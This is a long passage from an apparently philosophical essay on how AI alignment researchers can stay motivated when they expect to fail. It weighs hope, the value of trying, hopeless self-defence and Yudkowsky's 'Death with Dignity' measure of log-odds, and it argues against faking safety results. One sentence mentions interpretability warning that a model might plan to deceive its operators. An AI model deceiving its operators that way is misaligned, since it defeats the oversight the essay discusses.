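More than half said that such problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Difficulty switching off was near the top of the list and hopelessness near the bottom, the opposite of what one might expect if low odds mainly made people give up. But the survey may have missed people who had already become discouraged and left, and people with problems may have been more likely to answer.

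*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a first-hand account of a residency in the summer of 2026, supports the idea that overcommitment is common. A senior programme manager suggested to its author that people burn out even without working very long hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to justify stopping. Residents could hear about AI over lunch, then go home to housemates who also worked on it.

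These problems may have little to do with AI. A commenter on Hazell's post compared the survey with studies of young academics. About a quarter of the young academics had symptoms of depression, and about half of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Many people in AI safety also live on short grants and fellowships. If insecure work causes much of the strain, longer contracts would help more than better odds of survival.

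Hazell asked an AI model how much work the field loses to poor mental health and got an estimate of 6–7%. This is only a rough guess, but if Ruth lost 7% of her output, about 460 fewer people would survive in expectation, which is more than the 250 her donations could save. So looking after her motivation is worth some of her working time.

### Three ways to close the gap

The forum post *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* starts from the worry that people who see no decent chance of success will do nothing, even when some action would improve the odds. It lists three ways to avoid this:

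1. They can change their psychology, so that low odds no longer stop them. The post calls this the ideal solution but thinks it is very hard.
2. They can change their beliefs, by persuading themselves that something they do will make success likely.
3. They can change their goals, as Yudkowsky proposes, and aim to improve humanity's odds rather than to save it.

The post calls the second option "hope", but its objection is to false optimism, and Ruth can hope for success without raising her estimate of the odds. Beliefs are connected, so a false one leads to others. If Ruth overestimated adoption, for example, policy work would look less valuable to her. A new goal can also lead her astray, but she needn't believe anything false to adopt it.

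### The climber's leap

William James thought that believing you will succeed can sometimes help you succeed. In "The Sentiment of Rationality", a late nineteenth-century essay, he imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap, unlike anything he has tried before. If the climber trusts himself, his feet will be steady and he will probably make it, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, then jump in despair and fall. James concluded that the climber would be wise to believe what he wants to be true.

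The climber's case is special because his confidence changes his odds. Suppose he has a 90% chance of landing safely if he is 90% confident, and a 10% chance if he is 10% confident. Either belief would be accurate once he held it, so he can't choose between them on the evidence, and he may as well choose the one that will probably save him.

Ruth's detector is different. Suppose its chance of working is 45% plus a quarter of her confidence. Then 60% is the only accurate estimate (0.45 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.60). If she convinced herself the chance was 90%, the actual chance would rise to 67.5%. Her added confidence would have helped, but her estimate would still be 22.5 points too high.

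Ruth's confidence would make almost no difference to whether alignment succeeds. If it doubled what she achieved, the chance of success would rise from 5% to about 5.0001%. Even if all 5,000 researchers became so confident that the field doubled its effort, and this doubled the odds, the chance would be only 9.5%, so their shared belief that success was likely would still be false. The climber also has no other way down and needs his confidence only for a moment, while Ruth has other options and would need hers for years.

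AI companies' expectations of one another are more like the climber's case. A company may be willing to slow down only if it thinks its rivals will. If they all expect a race, they will race, even though they might have held back if they had all expected restraint. Companies would probably want inspections as well as optimism before they trusted one another, but people who announce that nobody will ever slow down might still help to make that true. Ruth's private beliefs don't have this effect, but when she speaks in public, she could say what would make a slowdown more likely as well as how unlikely it seems now.

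### Hope as a protection against demoralization

Some philosophers influenced by Kant defend hope on the grounds that losing it weakens motivation. Kant thought that people have a duty to work towards a world in which virtue and happiness go together, but that they may lose heart if they come to think it impossible. Andrew Chignell develops this into roughly the following argument. People ought to pursue certain moral ends, but a person who despairs of reaching them becomes demoralized and finds it harder to keep trying. So she has a moral reason to sustain her hope, provided the evidence doesn't rule success out. Chignell has applied the idea to people who avoid factory-farmed meat but suspect that their choices change nothing. Jakob Huber makes a similar case about politics, where people depend on the efforts of many others and can rarely see what their own contribution achieves.

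The argument suits Ruth, since she may never learn whether she made a difference, and it doesn't require her to exaggerate her chances. But it assumes that despair weakens people's resolve, and the evidence for that is mixed. The students in the handgrip study kept trying at an impossible task, and Gould's AIDS activists protested boldly after widespread despair. The argument is strongest for people who notice that they work worse when they stop hoping. Ruth's colleague Ines, who stays because her work could prevent fraud this year, may not need it.

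The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas gave a different reason to think that hope helps people act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people hope for things that are difficult but possible, and that knowing both the difficulty and the possibility makes them try harder. This is close to Brehm's idea that effort rises with difficulty as long as success is possible. Aquinas also warned that inexperience and drunkenness make people hopeful.

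### Advice that leaves the odds alone

In his essay series *Replacing Guilt*, Soares, of MIRI, tries to change how people respond to bad odds without changing their estimate of the odds. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) recommends the series as a starting place for any reader. Soares thinks guilt is an unreliable source of motivation. He advises people to work for things because they care about them, to accept that they may lose, and to do what they can within human limits instead of blaming themselves for not working to exhaustion. He suggests that people who despair treat the feeling as a sign that something is worth saving, and use it as motivation.

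Ruby writes less about guilt and more about grief. Ruby expects, with perhaps 90–95% confidence, that AI will destroy everyone, and compares this grief to loving someone who has a terminal illness. Ruby's advice draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings and act on their values anyway. Ruby considers it legitimate to change an emotion only by making one's beliefs more accurate or by changing the world, not by adopting more comfortable beliefs or using constant distraction to avoid the truth. People can feel dread and still enjoy a meal or a day with their children.

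They also differ on what people should do with painful feelings. Soares wants people to turn them into resolve, which could exhaust someone who already can't stop thinking about work. Ruby lets people have the feelings without having to put them to use, which seems safer for that person. Soares's advice is probably more helpful for someone who feels guilty when she stops work each evening.

Nobody seems to have tested either approach on alignment researchers. Gendolla's research gives Ruby's approach some indirect support, since a sad mood stops affecting effort when people can attribute it to something other than the task. If Ruth recognises that she is sad about the future, she may be less likely to conclude that today's experiment is too hard.

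Ruby's advice has risks too. Ruby thinks most people spend too little time looking at the danger, and would rather see them err by looking too much. A reader replied that this could become compulsive, with people repeatedly going over how bad things are in the hope of finally feeling differently. The reader instead recommended exposure and response prevention, a therapy in which people face a frightening thought without performing the rituals they use to control it. Someone who already thinks about AI all day is unlikely to make her estimate more accurate by spending another hour on the danger.

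Ruby also says that people should work hardest near the middle of the success curve and sacrifice less of their present lives near the bottom. At 5%, Ruth has a reason to take her holidays and spend more evenings with her friends, but an ordinary week of her research would still save about 13 people in expectation.

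## The value of trying when failure is likely

So far, Ruth's reasons for working on alignment have all depended on what the work might change. If her chance of making a difference fell to zero, those reasons would disappear. Some philosophers think that trying can be worth something even when it changes nothing. If they are right, a researcher who expects to fail could have a reason to continue that doesn't weaken as her odds of success fall.

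### Four arguments

The Stoics compared a good person to an archer. In Cicero's *De Finibus*, a dialogue from 45 BC, the Roman statesman Cato says that an archer's ultimate goal is to do all he can to aim straight. In a translation quoted by the psychiatrist Neel Burton, hitting the mark is "to be selected but not sought". The archer prefers a hit and chooses his arrow accordingly, but if a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, he has still achieved his ultimate goal.

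This argument assumes that a life goes well only if a person acts well, and that acting well is within her control in a way that results are not. The first assumption is a demanding one for Ruth, because the Stoics held that health, wealth and even life are worth choosing but aren't strictly good, and she would have to say the same about humanity's survival. Critics have long asked how it can be a virtue to choose carefully between things that are neither good nor bad. Ruth could accept a weaker version, in which survival is good but she should judge her own conduct by how well she pursued it.

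Kant reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that only a good will is good without qualification, since intelligence, courage and self-control can all make a bad person more dangerous. He thought a good will is good because of what the person wills, so it would keep its full worth even if bad luck prevented the person from achieving anything. He added that the person must use every means in her power, not merely wish for the result.

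If Kant is right, failing at alignment research wouldn't make Ruth a worse person, but it doesn't follow that a person of good will would choose that research. She could also leave the field for a good reason without becoming a worse person.

The third argument concerns protest. *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (Hill, 1991) considers people who denounce a serious injustice at some risk to themselves, with no reasonable hope of stopping it. Their critics find this foolish, or suspect them of wanting to look morally pure. Hill replies that someone who stays silent while her own group does wrong remains associated with the wrong. By protesting, she dissociates herself from it, and a decent person has reason to care about that for its own sake. In a line quoted in *Futile Resistance as Protest* (Flanigan, 2023), Hill writes that what makes such a protest commendable is "not intended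 results but the underlying values expressed".

On this view, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic would have had value even if nobody had read his post. But the argument supports speaking out or leaving more than it supports another year of work on a detector. It may even count against staying for a researcher at a company like Anthropic.

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) identifies difficulty as a fourth source of value. In her account, an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product, which the person must bring about competently, with some understanding of how their actions lead to it. Walking up a mountain can be an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the top isn't. Bradford thinks difficulty is valuable because it takes intense effort, and because exercising the will is good in itself, as exercising reason is.

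An attempt that produces nothing isn't an achievement by this definition. But people who fail can exert their will just as much as people who succeed, so a failed attempt may have some of the same value. And if Ruth's detector works but alignment fails anyway, she will still have achieved something difficult.

### Hopeless self-defence

These arguments are easy to accept when the attempt hurts nobody. Self-defence is a harder case, because the person who tries and fails also injures or kills someone. Philosophers usually think a person may harm an attacker only if doing so has a reasonable chance of averting the threat, which is called the success condition. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, quotes Suzanne Uniacke's version, which says that a defender who doesn't believe his force can fend off the threat at least "to some extent" can't justify it as self-defence, or even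 as attempted self-defence.

In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to the Treblinka death camp. They knew they would almost certainly die whether or not they fought, and one of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history". The success condition permits defensive force only if it has a reasonable chance of averting the threat, so it implies that they had no right to kill the soldiers in self-defence and should have submitted. Hardly anyone can accept that conclusion, and the philosopher Daniel Statman, who raised the problem in 2008, thought it was enough to refute any theory that implied it.

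Statman's solution, which *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth, 2022) quotes at length, is that the fighters were defending their honour as well as their lives. An aggressor who overpowers people also treats them as objects, which threatens their honour. By resisting, the victims show him, themselves and anyone watching that they are not objects. Their resistance therefore "necessarily" succeeds in protecting their honour, and it meets the success condition even if all of them die.

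Hereth replies with a dilemma. If victims keep their honour only by fighting back, then those who went to Treblinka without fighting lost theirs, as did every rape victim who didn't resist, and they ought to feel ashamed. Hereth rightly finds this repugnant. If victims keep their honour either way, they don't need to harm anyone to preserve it, so the resistance fails another standard test, which permits only the least harmful way of averting a threat. Joseph Bowen similarly objects that Statman must explain why a victim couldn't affirm her honour by gentler means.

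Flanigan also questions how much harm defending honour could justify. People don't think that a grave insult permits violence, which suggests that threats to honour are fairly minor. If so, they can't justify killing. Helen Frowe, who prefers to speak of moral standing, says that the threat to a victim's standing grows with the physical attack and adds to it. Flanigan tests this with a man who beats someone so badly that the victim will need a wheelchair for a long time, and whose contempt is 40% as bad as the beating. Suppose that neither wrong alone would justify killing him, but the two together would. On Frowe's view, the victim may then kill him to prevent the attack. That would mean people have misjudged what counts as a proportionate response to ordinary assaults, as well as to those where defence is hopeless.

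Flanigan's own answer is that doomed victims are protesting rather than defending anything. Their protest is justified because it is the fitting response to a wrong they can't prevent, as gratitude is the fitting response to kindness. His example is Frederick Douglass, who fought the "slave breaker" Covey, telling him he would resist "come what might". Douglass won, but Flanigan thinks he would have been just as justified if he had lost. Sometimes saying "no" to a wrong is inadequate without a forceful act.

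This explanation seems better than Statman's because it doesn't imply that people who submitted lost anything. A response can be fitting without being required. But the explanation relies on treating fittingness as basic, and it offers little further argument to a critic who doubts that hurting someone can be a fitting way to express oneself.

### How far alignment research resembles it

Ruth faces a danger that other people are creating. She expects to lose, but she doesn't want to wait passively. Some people who work on AI risk say they are prepared to go down fighting, and they may have something like the Warsaw uprising in mind.

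But her research isn't hopeless in the sense these philosophers mean. Her chance of making the difference is tiny but not zero, so she can believe, as Uniacke requires, that her work helps to some extent. She also doesn't attack anyone by debugging a detector, so she doesn't need the special justification that killing requires.

Ruth would need one if a faulty detector might lead to a dangerous release, because the victims would be innocent. Philosophers of self-defence set a much stricter standard for harming bystanders than for harming attackers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), the good achieved must considerably exceed the harm to bystanders. Ruth couldn't meet that standard by appealing to her honour or hard work.

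Flanigan also thinks protest is fitting only when the protester directs it at whoever is responsible for the wrong, so "shouting into the void" doesn't count. A researcher who resigns publicly or signs an open letter to AI companies meets this requirement, but one who fixes a bug usually doesn't, because that work isn't addressed to anyone.

The most important difference is what else the person could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Statman's in which gunmen have surrounded a man called Wayne, who can shoot one or two of them before the rest kill him. Wayne has no better use for his last bullets. If he could use them to help a child escape from the house next door, firing them for the sake of his honour would be hard to defend. Ruth faces that kind of choice every day, because she has other ways to save people.

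### Working without expecting to win

Some people who write about AI risk describe a motivation that doesn't depend on expected success. In *Solemn Courage*, aysja (2026) writes about losing faith in a book on the danger. Its sentences look small beside "the looming god machines", and aysja wonders why anyone would listen. Sometimes the doubt lifts, although nothing about the danger has changed. aysja insists that outcomes matter but says the motivation doesn't come from them.

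Another writer claims that people can believe the world is doomed and that nothing they do will change this, yet be at peace and still work hard to save it. The writer points to survival video games, in which the enemies get stronger until the player dies. Players know they can't win, yet they try hard and enjoy themselves. The writer admits that players can see their progress by comparing how long they lasted with their previous attempt, while AI researchers have no such score.

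A reader strongly disagreed, arguing that people shouldn't do something that has no chance of helping and should look for something with a better chance. The reader added that dignity in Yudkowsky's sense comes from improving the odds of survival, not from making attempts. The writer largely agreed, explaining that the hopeless case was an extreme example. The writer said that someone who could work calmly even then could do so at better odds, and should still choose whatever work seemed most likely to help.

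The writer and the reader disagree less than it first appears, because the writer is describing how a person can feel while working and the reader is describing how she should choose the work. aysja's essay is also about motivation. Enjoying work doesn't show that it was worth choosing, just as a surgeon's enjoyment of tying a neat knot doesn't show that the patient needed an operation.

The writer also tells a story that supports a different argument. In a strategy game against another person, the writer had lost nearly everything and could build only boxes of dirt, but kept playing out of stubbornness. The opponent grew careless, and the writer won by throwing dirt. A person who feels certain that a cause is hopeless may be wrong, and continuing gives her time to find out. This is a good reason not to quit at the first moment of despair. But it depends on a chance of success, so it isn't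 a reason to value trying apart from that chance. People also tell stories about their comebacks far more often than about games they refused to concede and then lost.

### The archer still has to aim

If Ruth decides that trying is valuable in itself, she still doesn't know what to try. Suppose she has to choose between her detector and a neglected project that would save three times as many people. On either project, she would work the same hours, care as much and face equally hard problems. If only effort counts, she has no reason to prefer either one.

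The kind of value Bradford describes could even favour the worse choice. If Ruth spent a year finding a training method by hand when AI agents could find it in hours, her result might be a greater achievement than running the agents, but it wouldn't protect any more people.

A defender of effort can answer that someone who ignores the better project isn't really trying. An archer who doesn't check the wind, or who uses a bent arrow because he likes how it looks, hasn't done all he can to hit the target. Kant required a person to use every means in her power. The University of Vermont's *CLAS 196/PHIL196*, a collection of Stoic texts, includes a passage from Cicero that defines the final good as a life of applying knowledge of nature and selecting what accords with it. The Stoics wanted people to choose well, and a person who works hard at something pointless has not done so.

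This answer is right, but it loses most of what made effort attractive as a guide. To find the most effective means, Ruth has to estimate what each project would achieve, as she would if she cared only about results. She would then choose the same project whether she aimed to try honestly or to maximize expected impact, so the idea of effort gives her no new information.

The answer also depends on how Ruth describes her goal. The archer has only one target, but Ruth has to choose among several. If her goal is to build a detector, doing all she can would never lead her to policy work, though it might if her goal is to help humanity survive. Someone who wants to judge herself by effort should therefore name the broadest goal she actually cares about, which for Ruth is humanity's survival.

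Even then, effort is easier to fake than results, including to oneself. Ruth can count the hours she worked more easily than she can tell whether they helped, so she may come to treat tiredness as evidence that she is doing her best. Yudkowsky warned about a version of this in his essay "Trying to Try". To check, she can ask what she would do differently if nobody, including herself, gave her credit for effort. If she can think of something, such as showing the detector to a hostile critic, she wasn't yet doing all she could.

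The values in these arguments might still matter alongside results. In *Symbolic Value*, Adams (1997) suggests how to weigh them, with an episode from the life of Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian who opposed Hitler. In June 1940, he was in a café when the loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. The other customers jumped up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute and whispered to his stunned friend to do the same, because they would now have to take risks for other things. He later joined the conspiracy against Hitler, and the Nazis executed him for it.

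Adams thinks it would have been admirable for Bonhoeffer to refuse the Nazi salute even if refusing achieved nothing, because being for the good and against the bad is a large part of virtue, and people need to express what they stand for. He would like the story better if Bonhoeffer had not saluted. But Adams thinks a realistic chance of producing a significant good should usually take priority over a purely symbolic act. Refusing to salute would have been irresponsible if Bonhoeffer could have ensured a plot's success by pretending to be a Nazi. It might have been the best thing he could do if there was no hope of successful resistance, and Adams suspects that this was closer to his real situation.

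Resigning in protest from an AI company, for a safety researcher, resembles refusing the salute. If Ruth worked there and her presence doubled the chance that the company used her detector, without making its other work more dangerous, she would be wrong to resign as a gesture. If the company ignored everything she found, she would have much less to lose by leaving and saying why.

The philosopher Tena Thau is less willing to give symbolic value any weight when lives are at stake. In *What's the point of protest* (2023), she discusses the people who marched against the Iraq war under the slogan "Not in Our Name". She thinks they were trying to stop the war and should have tried harder. She writes that any integrity they kept by expressing disapproval "means nothing" next to the more than 300,000 people the war killed.

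Thau's objection is strongest when the expressive act takes the place of something more useful. Suppose Ruth counts loyalty to her cause as worth ten lives. Her loyalty won't affect a choice between saving 6,600 people and saving 20,000. But it would matter if her prospects became so poor that her research would save only 245 people in expectation, while her donations would save 250. She would then stay in research, and five more people would die on average so that she could remain loyal. It is hard to see how she could justify that to them. If the two options saved equal numbers, she could reasonably choose based on loyalty.

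In most comparisons, these values are equal across the options. Ruth could show as good a will, and work as hard, in policy work or in raising money for malaria nets. The values give her a reason to prefer serious work to idleness. Only the value of protest gives her a special reason to oppose this danger, and she can protest in an evening.

### Admirable or required

Even if trying is valuable in itself, Ruth may not have to do it. Flanigan says that fitting acts are more than permitted but less than required, since nobody has a duty to praise everyone who deserves praise. Victims of a wrong may choose not to resist, partly because resisting could expose them to further harm. Flanigan also discusses Bernard Boxill's earlier, stronger view that people are required to protest wrongs done to them even when it does no good.

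Flanigan makes an exception for people who act on behalf of others, because they can't waive a complaint that belongs to someone else. This exception doesn't cover Ruth, even though most of the people she hopes to save are strangers. A duty to strangers is a duty to help them, and they have no reason to care whether she does it with a detector or a treaty, and gain nothing from work that can't help.

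How much Ruth must sacrifice matters too. Many philosophers think that people must rescue others when they can do so without sacrificing too much, and ten years of a person's working life is a great deal to demand. A stricter moralist would answer that 6,600 lives are enough to justify that demand, and anyone who agrees has a strong case that Ruth has a duty to continue. But this case depends on the number of lives, so it weakens as her odds fall and can't require her to continue when nothing she does will help.

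Smaller demands, which Ruth can meet without making alignment her career, are easier to defend. She should tell her employer the truth if her detector fails, and she shouldn't help a company do something she believes is reckless. If she has good evidence of a danger that outsiders can't see, she may have to report it even if she doubts anyone will act.

Hereth's argument about shame also applies here. If leaving a probably doomed effort were dishonourable, a researcher who left because she was exhausted or wanted to look after her children ought to be ashamed. That seems as wrong about her as it does about victims who don't fight back. Adams, too, is sceptical of any general rule about how to stand up for the good in a hopeless situation, and calls it a matter of vocation. Two people with the same odds and abilities might then choose differently, one staying to run experiments and the other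 going home, without either necessarily making a mistake.

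## Dignity measured in log-odds of survival

In a post on 1 April 2022 announcing that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity", Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for people who expect to fail. It resembles the Stoic archer's goal of aiming well, except that it depends on results.

Yudkowsky wanted to solve a problem of motivation. He thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was so close to zero that useful work would no longer feel useful. If a project doubles that chance from 0.01% to 0.02%, a researcher who rounds both figures will feel that she has taken humanity "from 0% to 0%".

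Yudkowsky suggested that people in this position stop basing their feelings on whether humanity survives and aim instead to help it die with slightly more dignity. He measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds adds one bit. A 0.01% chance of survival is a little over 13 bits short of even odds. Someone who adds one bit has closed about a thirteenth of that gap and can take pride in it even if everyone dies. Yudkowsky acknowledges that enough bits would mean humanity survived, but he advises readers not to get their hopes up.

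One of his examples is Chris Olah's research into what happens inside AI models. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, it would let someone at an AI company warn that a model might be planning to deceive its operators, and that managers would then find reasonable-sounding grounds for going ahead. He still thought this would be "a better look on our tombstone" than if nobody had tried to produce a warning. He felt much the same about MIRI's failed work on alignment, because without it people would have died wondering whether one serious attempt would have been enough.

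The date left many readers unsure how much of this Yudkowsky meant. Rob Bensinger, who worked with him at MIRI, explained in a comment that only two parts were jokes. One was the title, because a gloomy attitude isn't really a strategy for an organisation. The other was the final question and answer, where Yudkowsky pretends that the rest was an April Fool. Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed the comment. Bensinger added that the 0% wasn't literal, that MIRI hadn't given up, and that it didn't require its researchers to be pessimistic or to think in terms of dignity. Five MIRI researchers who answered his survey a year earlier gave estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranging from 66% to 98%. Yudkowsky had also talked about dying with dignity in conversations that MIRI published in late 2021, so the idea didn't start as an April Fool's joke.

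### Odds, not effort

Yudkowsky uses "death with dignity" to mean continuing to try to improve the odds of survival, though the phrase suggests calm acceptance. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, reports in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that when he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill people choosing to end their lives. Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, and replies "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up wouldn't improve the odds.

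Dignity in Yudkowsky's sense depends on how much someone's work changes the odds of survival, not on how hard they try. A researcher who works eighty hours a week on a method that can't help earns none, while someone who spends a lazy afternoon persuading a company to run a useful test earns some. Someone whose hard work speeds up a dangerous project loses some. The definition doesn't favour research over other work, so MIRI's later move into policy was dignified if it raised the odds by more than further research would have.

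Some of his examples don't clearly fit this definition. He finds dignity in a heroic attempt to build a warning system that fails because the latest model stores its data in a slightly different format. By his definition, that attempt counts only if it had some chance of helping when people made it, or if it left them better prepared for something else. He does give a reason to think it might count. If alignment turns out to be easier than he thinks, people will be able to take advantage only if they already have good researchers, sound methods and a habit of facing facts.

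### Bits and percentage points

When a person has one settled estimate of the chance of survival, she will choose the same project whether she tries to maximise the chance or its log-odds, because the log-odds rise whenever the chance rises.

The same gain in the probability of survival can be worth different amounts in log-odds. Ruth gives humanity a 24% chance of survival, and her career adds 0.8 in a million to it, which is about six millionths of a bit. For someone who put the chance at 0.1%, the same 0.8 in a million would be about a thousandth of a bit. That is more than 180 times as much dignity for the same expected number of people saved.

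This matters for choosing projects when the chance of survival is uncertain. Suppose a funder has a 10% credence that humanity's chance of survival is 50%, and a 90% credence that it is 0.1%. She can fund one of two projects. Project X raises the odds of survival by 20%, but only in the hopeful case, while Project Y doubles them, but only in the grim case.

| | Project X | Project Y |
|---|---|---|
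| Case in which it helps | Hopeful (10% credence) | Grim (90% credence) |
| Chance of survival in that case | 50% rises to 54.5% | 0.1% rises to 0.2% |
| Gain in that case, in bits | 0.26 | 1 |
| Average gain in bits | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| Average gain in percentage points | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Living people saved, on average | 38 million | 7.5 million |

Project Y earns more than thirty times as much dignity, but project X saves five times as many people. A funder who wants people to survive should choose X.

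She could avoid the conflict by averaging her credences into a single chance of survival, 5.09%, before taking the log-odds. X would then add 0.13 bits and Y 0.03, so X would be better on both scales. Yudkowsky doesn't say in his post whether to average before or after taking the log-odds.

Averaging first causes a different problem, which one of the post's early commenters noticed. Suppose the funder's overall estimate is 0.55% because she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, and she could find out which from a study. Her log-odds would rise by 0.9 bits if she learned it was 1% and fall by 2.5 if she learned it was 0.1%. On average, the study would lower her log-odds by 0.8 bits, although it harms nobody. If she judged herself by her log-odds, she would have a reason not to look, which is a serious flaw in a goal that is supposed to help people face reality. Her estimated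 probability would still average 0.55% after the study, and what she learned might help her choose a better project.

Someone replying to that commenter defends log-odds by comparing research to betting. If a gambler repeatedly stakes all her money on a 51% chance of doubling it, each bet is favourable on average, but she has only about one chance in 840 of avoiding bankruptcy after ten bets. If she expects many more opportunities, she does better to seek proportional gains, which compound. Different people's improvements to humanity's odds might compound in the same way. The person replying concludes that people should aim for the highest probability of survival in the long run, and use bits as a short-run guide while the odds are very low.

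An ordinary estimate of the chance of survival can include the effect of compounding. Suppose the odds would be 1 to 999 if nobody made any further progress, and there is a 1% chance that other researchers will double them nine times. If they do, one more doubling raises the chance of survival from 34% to 51%. Averaged over both cases, the extra doubling adds 0.27 percentage points, of which 0.17 come from the case where the others succeed. Someone who credited it with only 0.1 points would badly undervalue it because she had ignored other people's work. She would still need to estimate how likely that work was to succeed if she measured progress in bits.

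Logarithms are the right tool when humanity has to get past several dangers in a row. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two independent catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. The chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases it to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it to 3.2%. The five-point gain helps more than the forty-point gain because the chances multiply, so the proportion by which each one rises is what matters.

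The researchers then tested whether people see this. Across the experiments, 2,072 participants divided an imaginary budget among such risks. In the first experiment, they divided $100 million among three risks. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. According to the researchers' model of the first experiment, participants responded to the survival chances only about a quarter as strongly as they should have. They were much better at favouring the risks on which money would achieve most.

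So it matters whether the uncertain things are hurdles or rival possibilities. Finding a solution and getting companies to adopt it are hurdles. On Ruth's figures, doubling the chance of either one doubles her 5%, even though one starts at 20% and the other at 25%. The funder's hopeful and grim cases are rival possibilities, since only one can be true, so we should combine them by averaging the probabilities.

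Yudkowsky writes that he worked hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, because the success curve is steepest there. He now allows himself to try a little less hard. His reason makes sense only if he cares about the probability that people survive rather than the log-odds. If bits were what ultimately mattered, doubling the odds would be worth as much at 0.1% as at 50%, and he would have had no reason to save his greatest effort for the middle of the curve. The probability of survival should also guide research, though bits are useful for noticing progress that looks negligible as a percentage.

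### What Yudkowsky wants to protect

Yudkowsky also worried that despair harms people's judgement and behaviour. A person who can't bear the odds may start planning for an imaginary world in which her favourite scheme works. He thought she would find it easier to keep believing the truth if she had a goal she could still achieve in the real world.

Yudkowsky also wants to protect honesty towards other people. His imaginary questioner suggests lying about how much hope there is, to keep the public calm and to raise money from supporters. He answers that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say. If an unexpected opportunity then appears, they will need others to believe them quickly, and nobody will have a reason to. He also opposes running through the streets wailing, because the public would come to associate the danger with people who can't control themselves.

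Finally, Yudkowsky wanted to discourage desperate people from doing terrible things. His example is robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people who think about the consequences see only that the poor would be better off. Others also consider the chance of getting caught, the harm to everyone who needs a safe place to keep money, and what would happen if more people behaved like this. He thinks people in the first group should stop reasoning about expected value and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

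Careful reasoning about expected impact often leads to the same conclusion as that ordinary sense. Suppose Ruth could fake a test result to frighten a company into delaying a release. She thinks the trick has a 10% chance of working, and that it would then raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points. If someone exposed her, companies would stop trusting safety researchers, and the chance of survival would fall by 0.01 points. With a 50% chance of exposure, the trick would lead to about 330,000 additional deaths on average.

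But this answer depends on her guess about exposure. If she puts it at 5%, the same trick seems to save about 40,000 people. Someone who badly wants a scheme to work is likely to make that kind of mistake, and anyone who considers enough schemes will eventually find one whose flaws they can't see. Suppose one drastic scheme in a hundred would do good, and Ruth judges each scheme correctly nine times out of ten. Out of 1,000 schemes, she would approve nine of the ten good ones and 99 of the 990 bad ones. About 92% of the schemes she approved would do harm, so she would do better to follow a simple rule against fraud and violence.

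Yudkowsky claims that asking what is dignified gives the same answers as careful calculation, only faster. This is plausible for faking data, which hardly anyone would call dignified, but it works because people already associate dignity with decent behaviour. The log-odds definition leaves that association out, so someone who took it literally could fake a result whenever she calculated that doing so would improve the odds of survival.

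### If the scheme might work

Yudkowsky's main argument for restraint relies on his pessimism. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes, and he asks why anyone would violate their principles for a scheme that won't even save the world. He concludes that he is a relatively safe person to be near while the world is ending. But he leaves open what he would do if violating his principles would save the world. He says there might then be something to argue about, and tells readers not to take his words as a promise to play nice.

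This makes the limit weakest where people most need it. An argument that starts from near-certain failure does little to restrain Ruth's colleague Tomas, who thinks humanity will probably be fine. It also stops restraining a pessimist once she becomes convinced that a particular scheme would succeed, which is when she is most dangerous.

Yudkowsky answers the second case by comparing such a person to a film villain who explains a monstrous plan while the audience can see that it will go wrong. Someone who knows these stories will take it as a warning when she finds herself persuaded by an argument for doing something terrible. This is good advice for schemes that only seem likely to work.

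It doesn't fully cover a scheme that still looks sound after that suspicion. Yudkowsky thinks that in a field as treacherous as alignment, a plan that seems certain to work, even to him, has perhaps a 50% chance. If only the numbers mattered, an even chance of saving 8.3 billion people would justify almost any crime. A person who wants her limits to hold even then needs a reason that doesn't depend on the odds. Many moral philosophers would say that people have a right not to be deceived or killed for others' benefit, however large. Ruth also has a more practical reason, which is that other people can rely on her test results only if her honesty doesn't vary with her estimate of the odds.

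The drawback of a strict rule is that it would forbid a lie that really would save everyone. But Ruth is very unlikely to have good evidence that a lie would do that. She is much more likely to come across a bad scheme that only looks as if it would.

For honest sacrifices, however, the size of the benefit ought to count. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* observed that a drastic step might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but perhaps not if it improved them by 0.02%. Measuring the benefit in bits hides this difference, because raising the chance from 2% to 4% adds one bit, as does raising it from 0.02% to 0.04%. On average, the first saves 166 million living people and the second saves 1.7 million. Someone deciding how much health or savings to give up for one bit would first have to convert that bit into lives.

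### The vault

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accepted Yudkowsky's odds for the sake of argument but thought the new goal would make people worse at finding plans. He imagined a man whose mother is starving inside a vault. The man is not a burglar, and professionals fitted the door. An adviser tells him that he probably won't get it open before she dies. He should therefore look for dignified plans, which would work if the installers had made a mistake, and not get his hopes up. In that position, Turner would rather look for a way to get his mother out, while remembering that he was unlikely to find one. He thought this would also be a better way to find the dignified plans.

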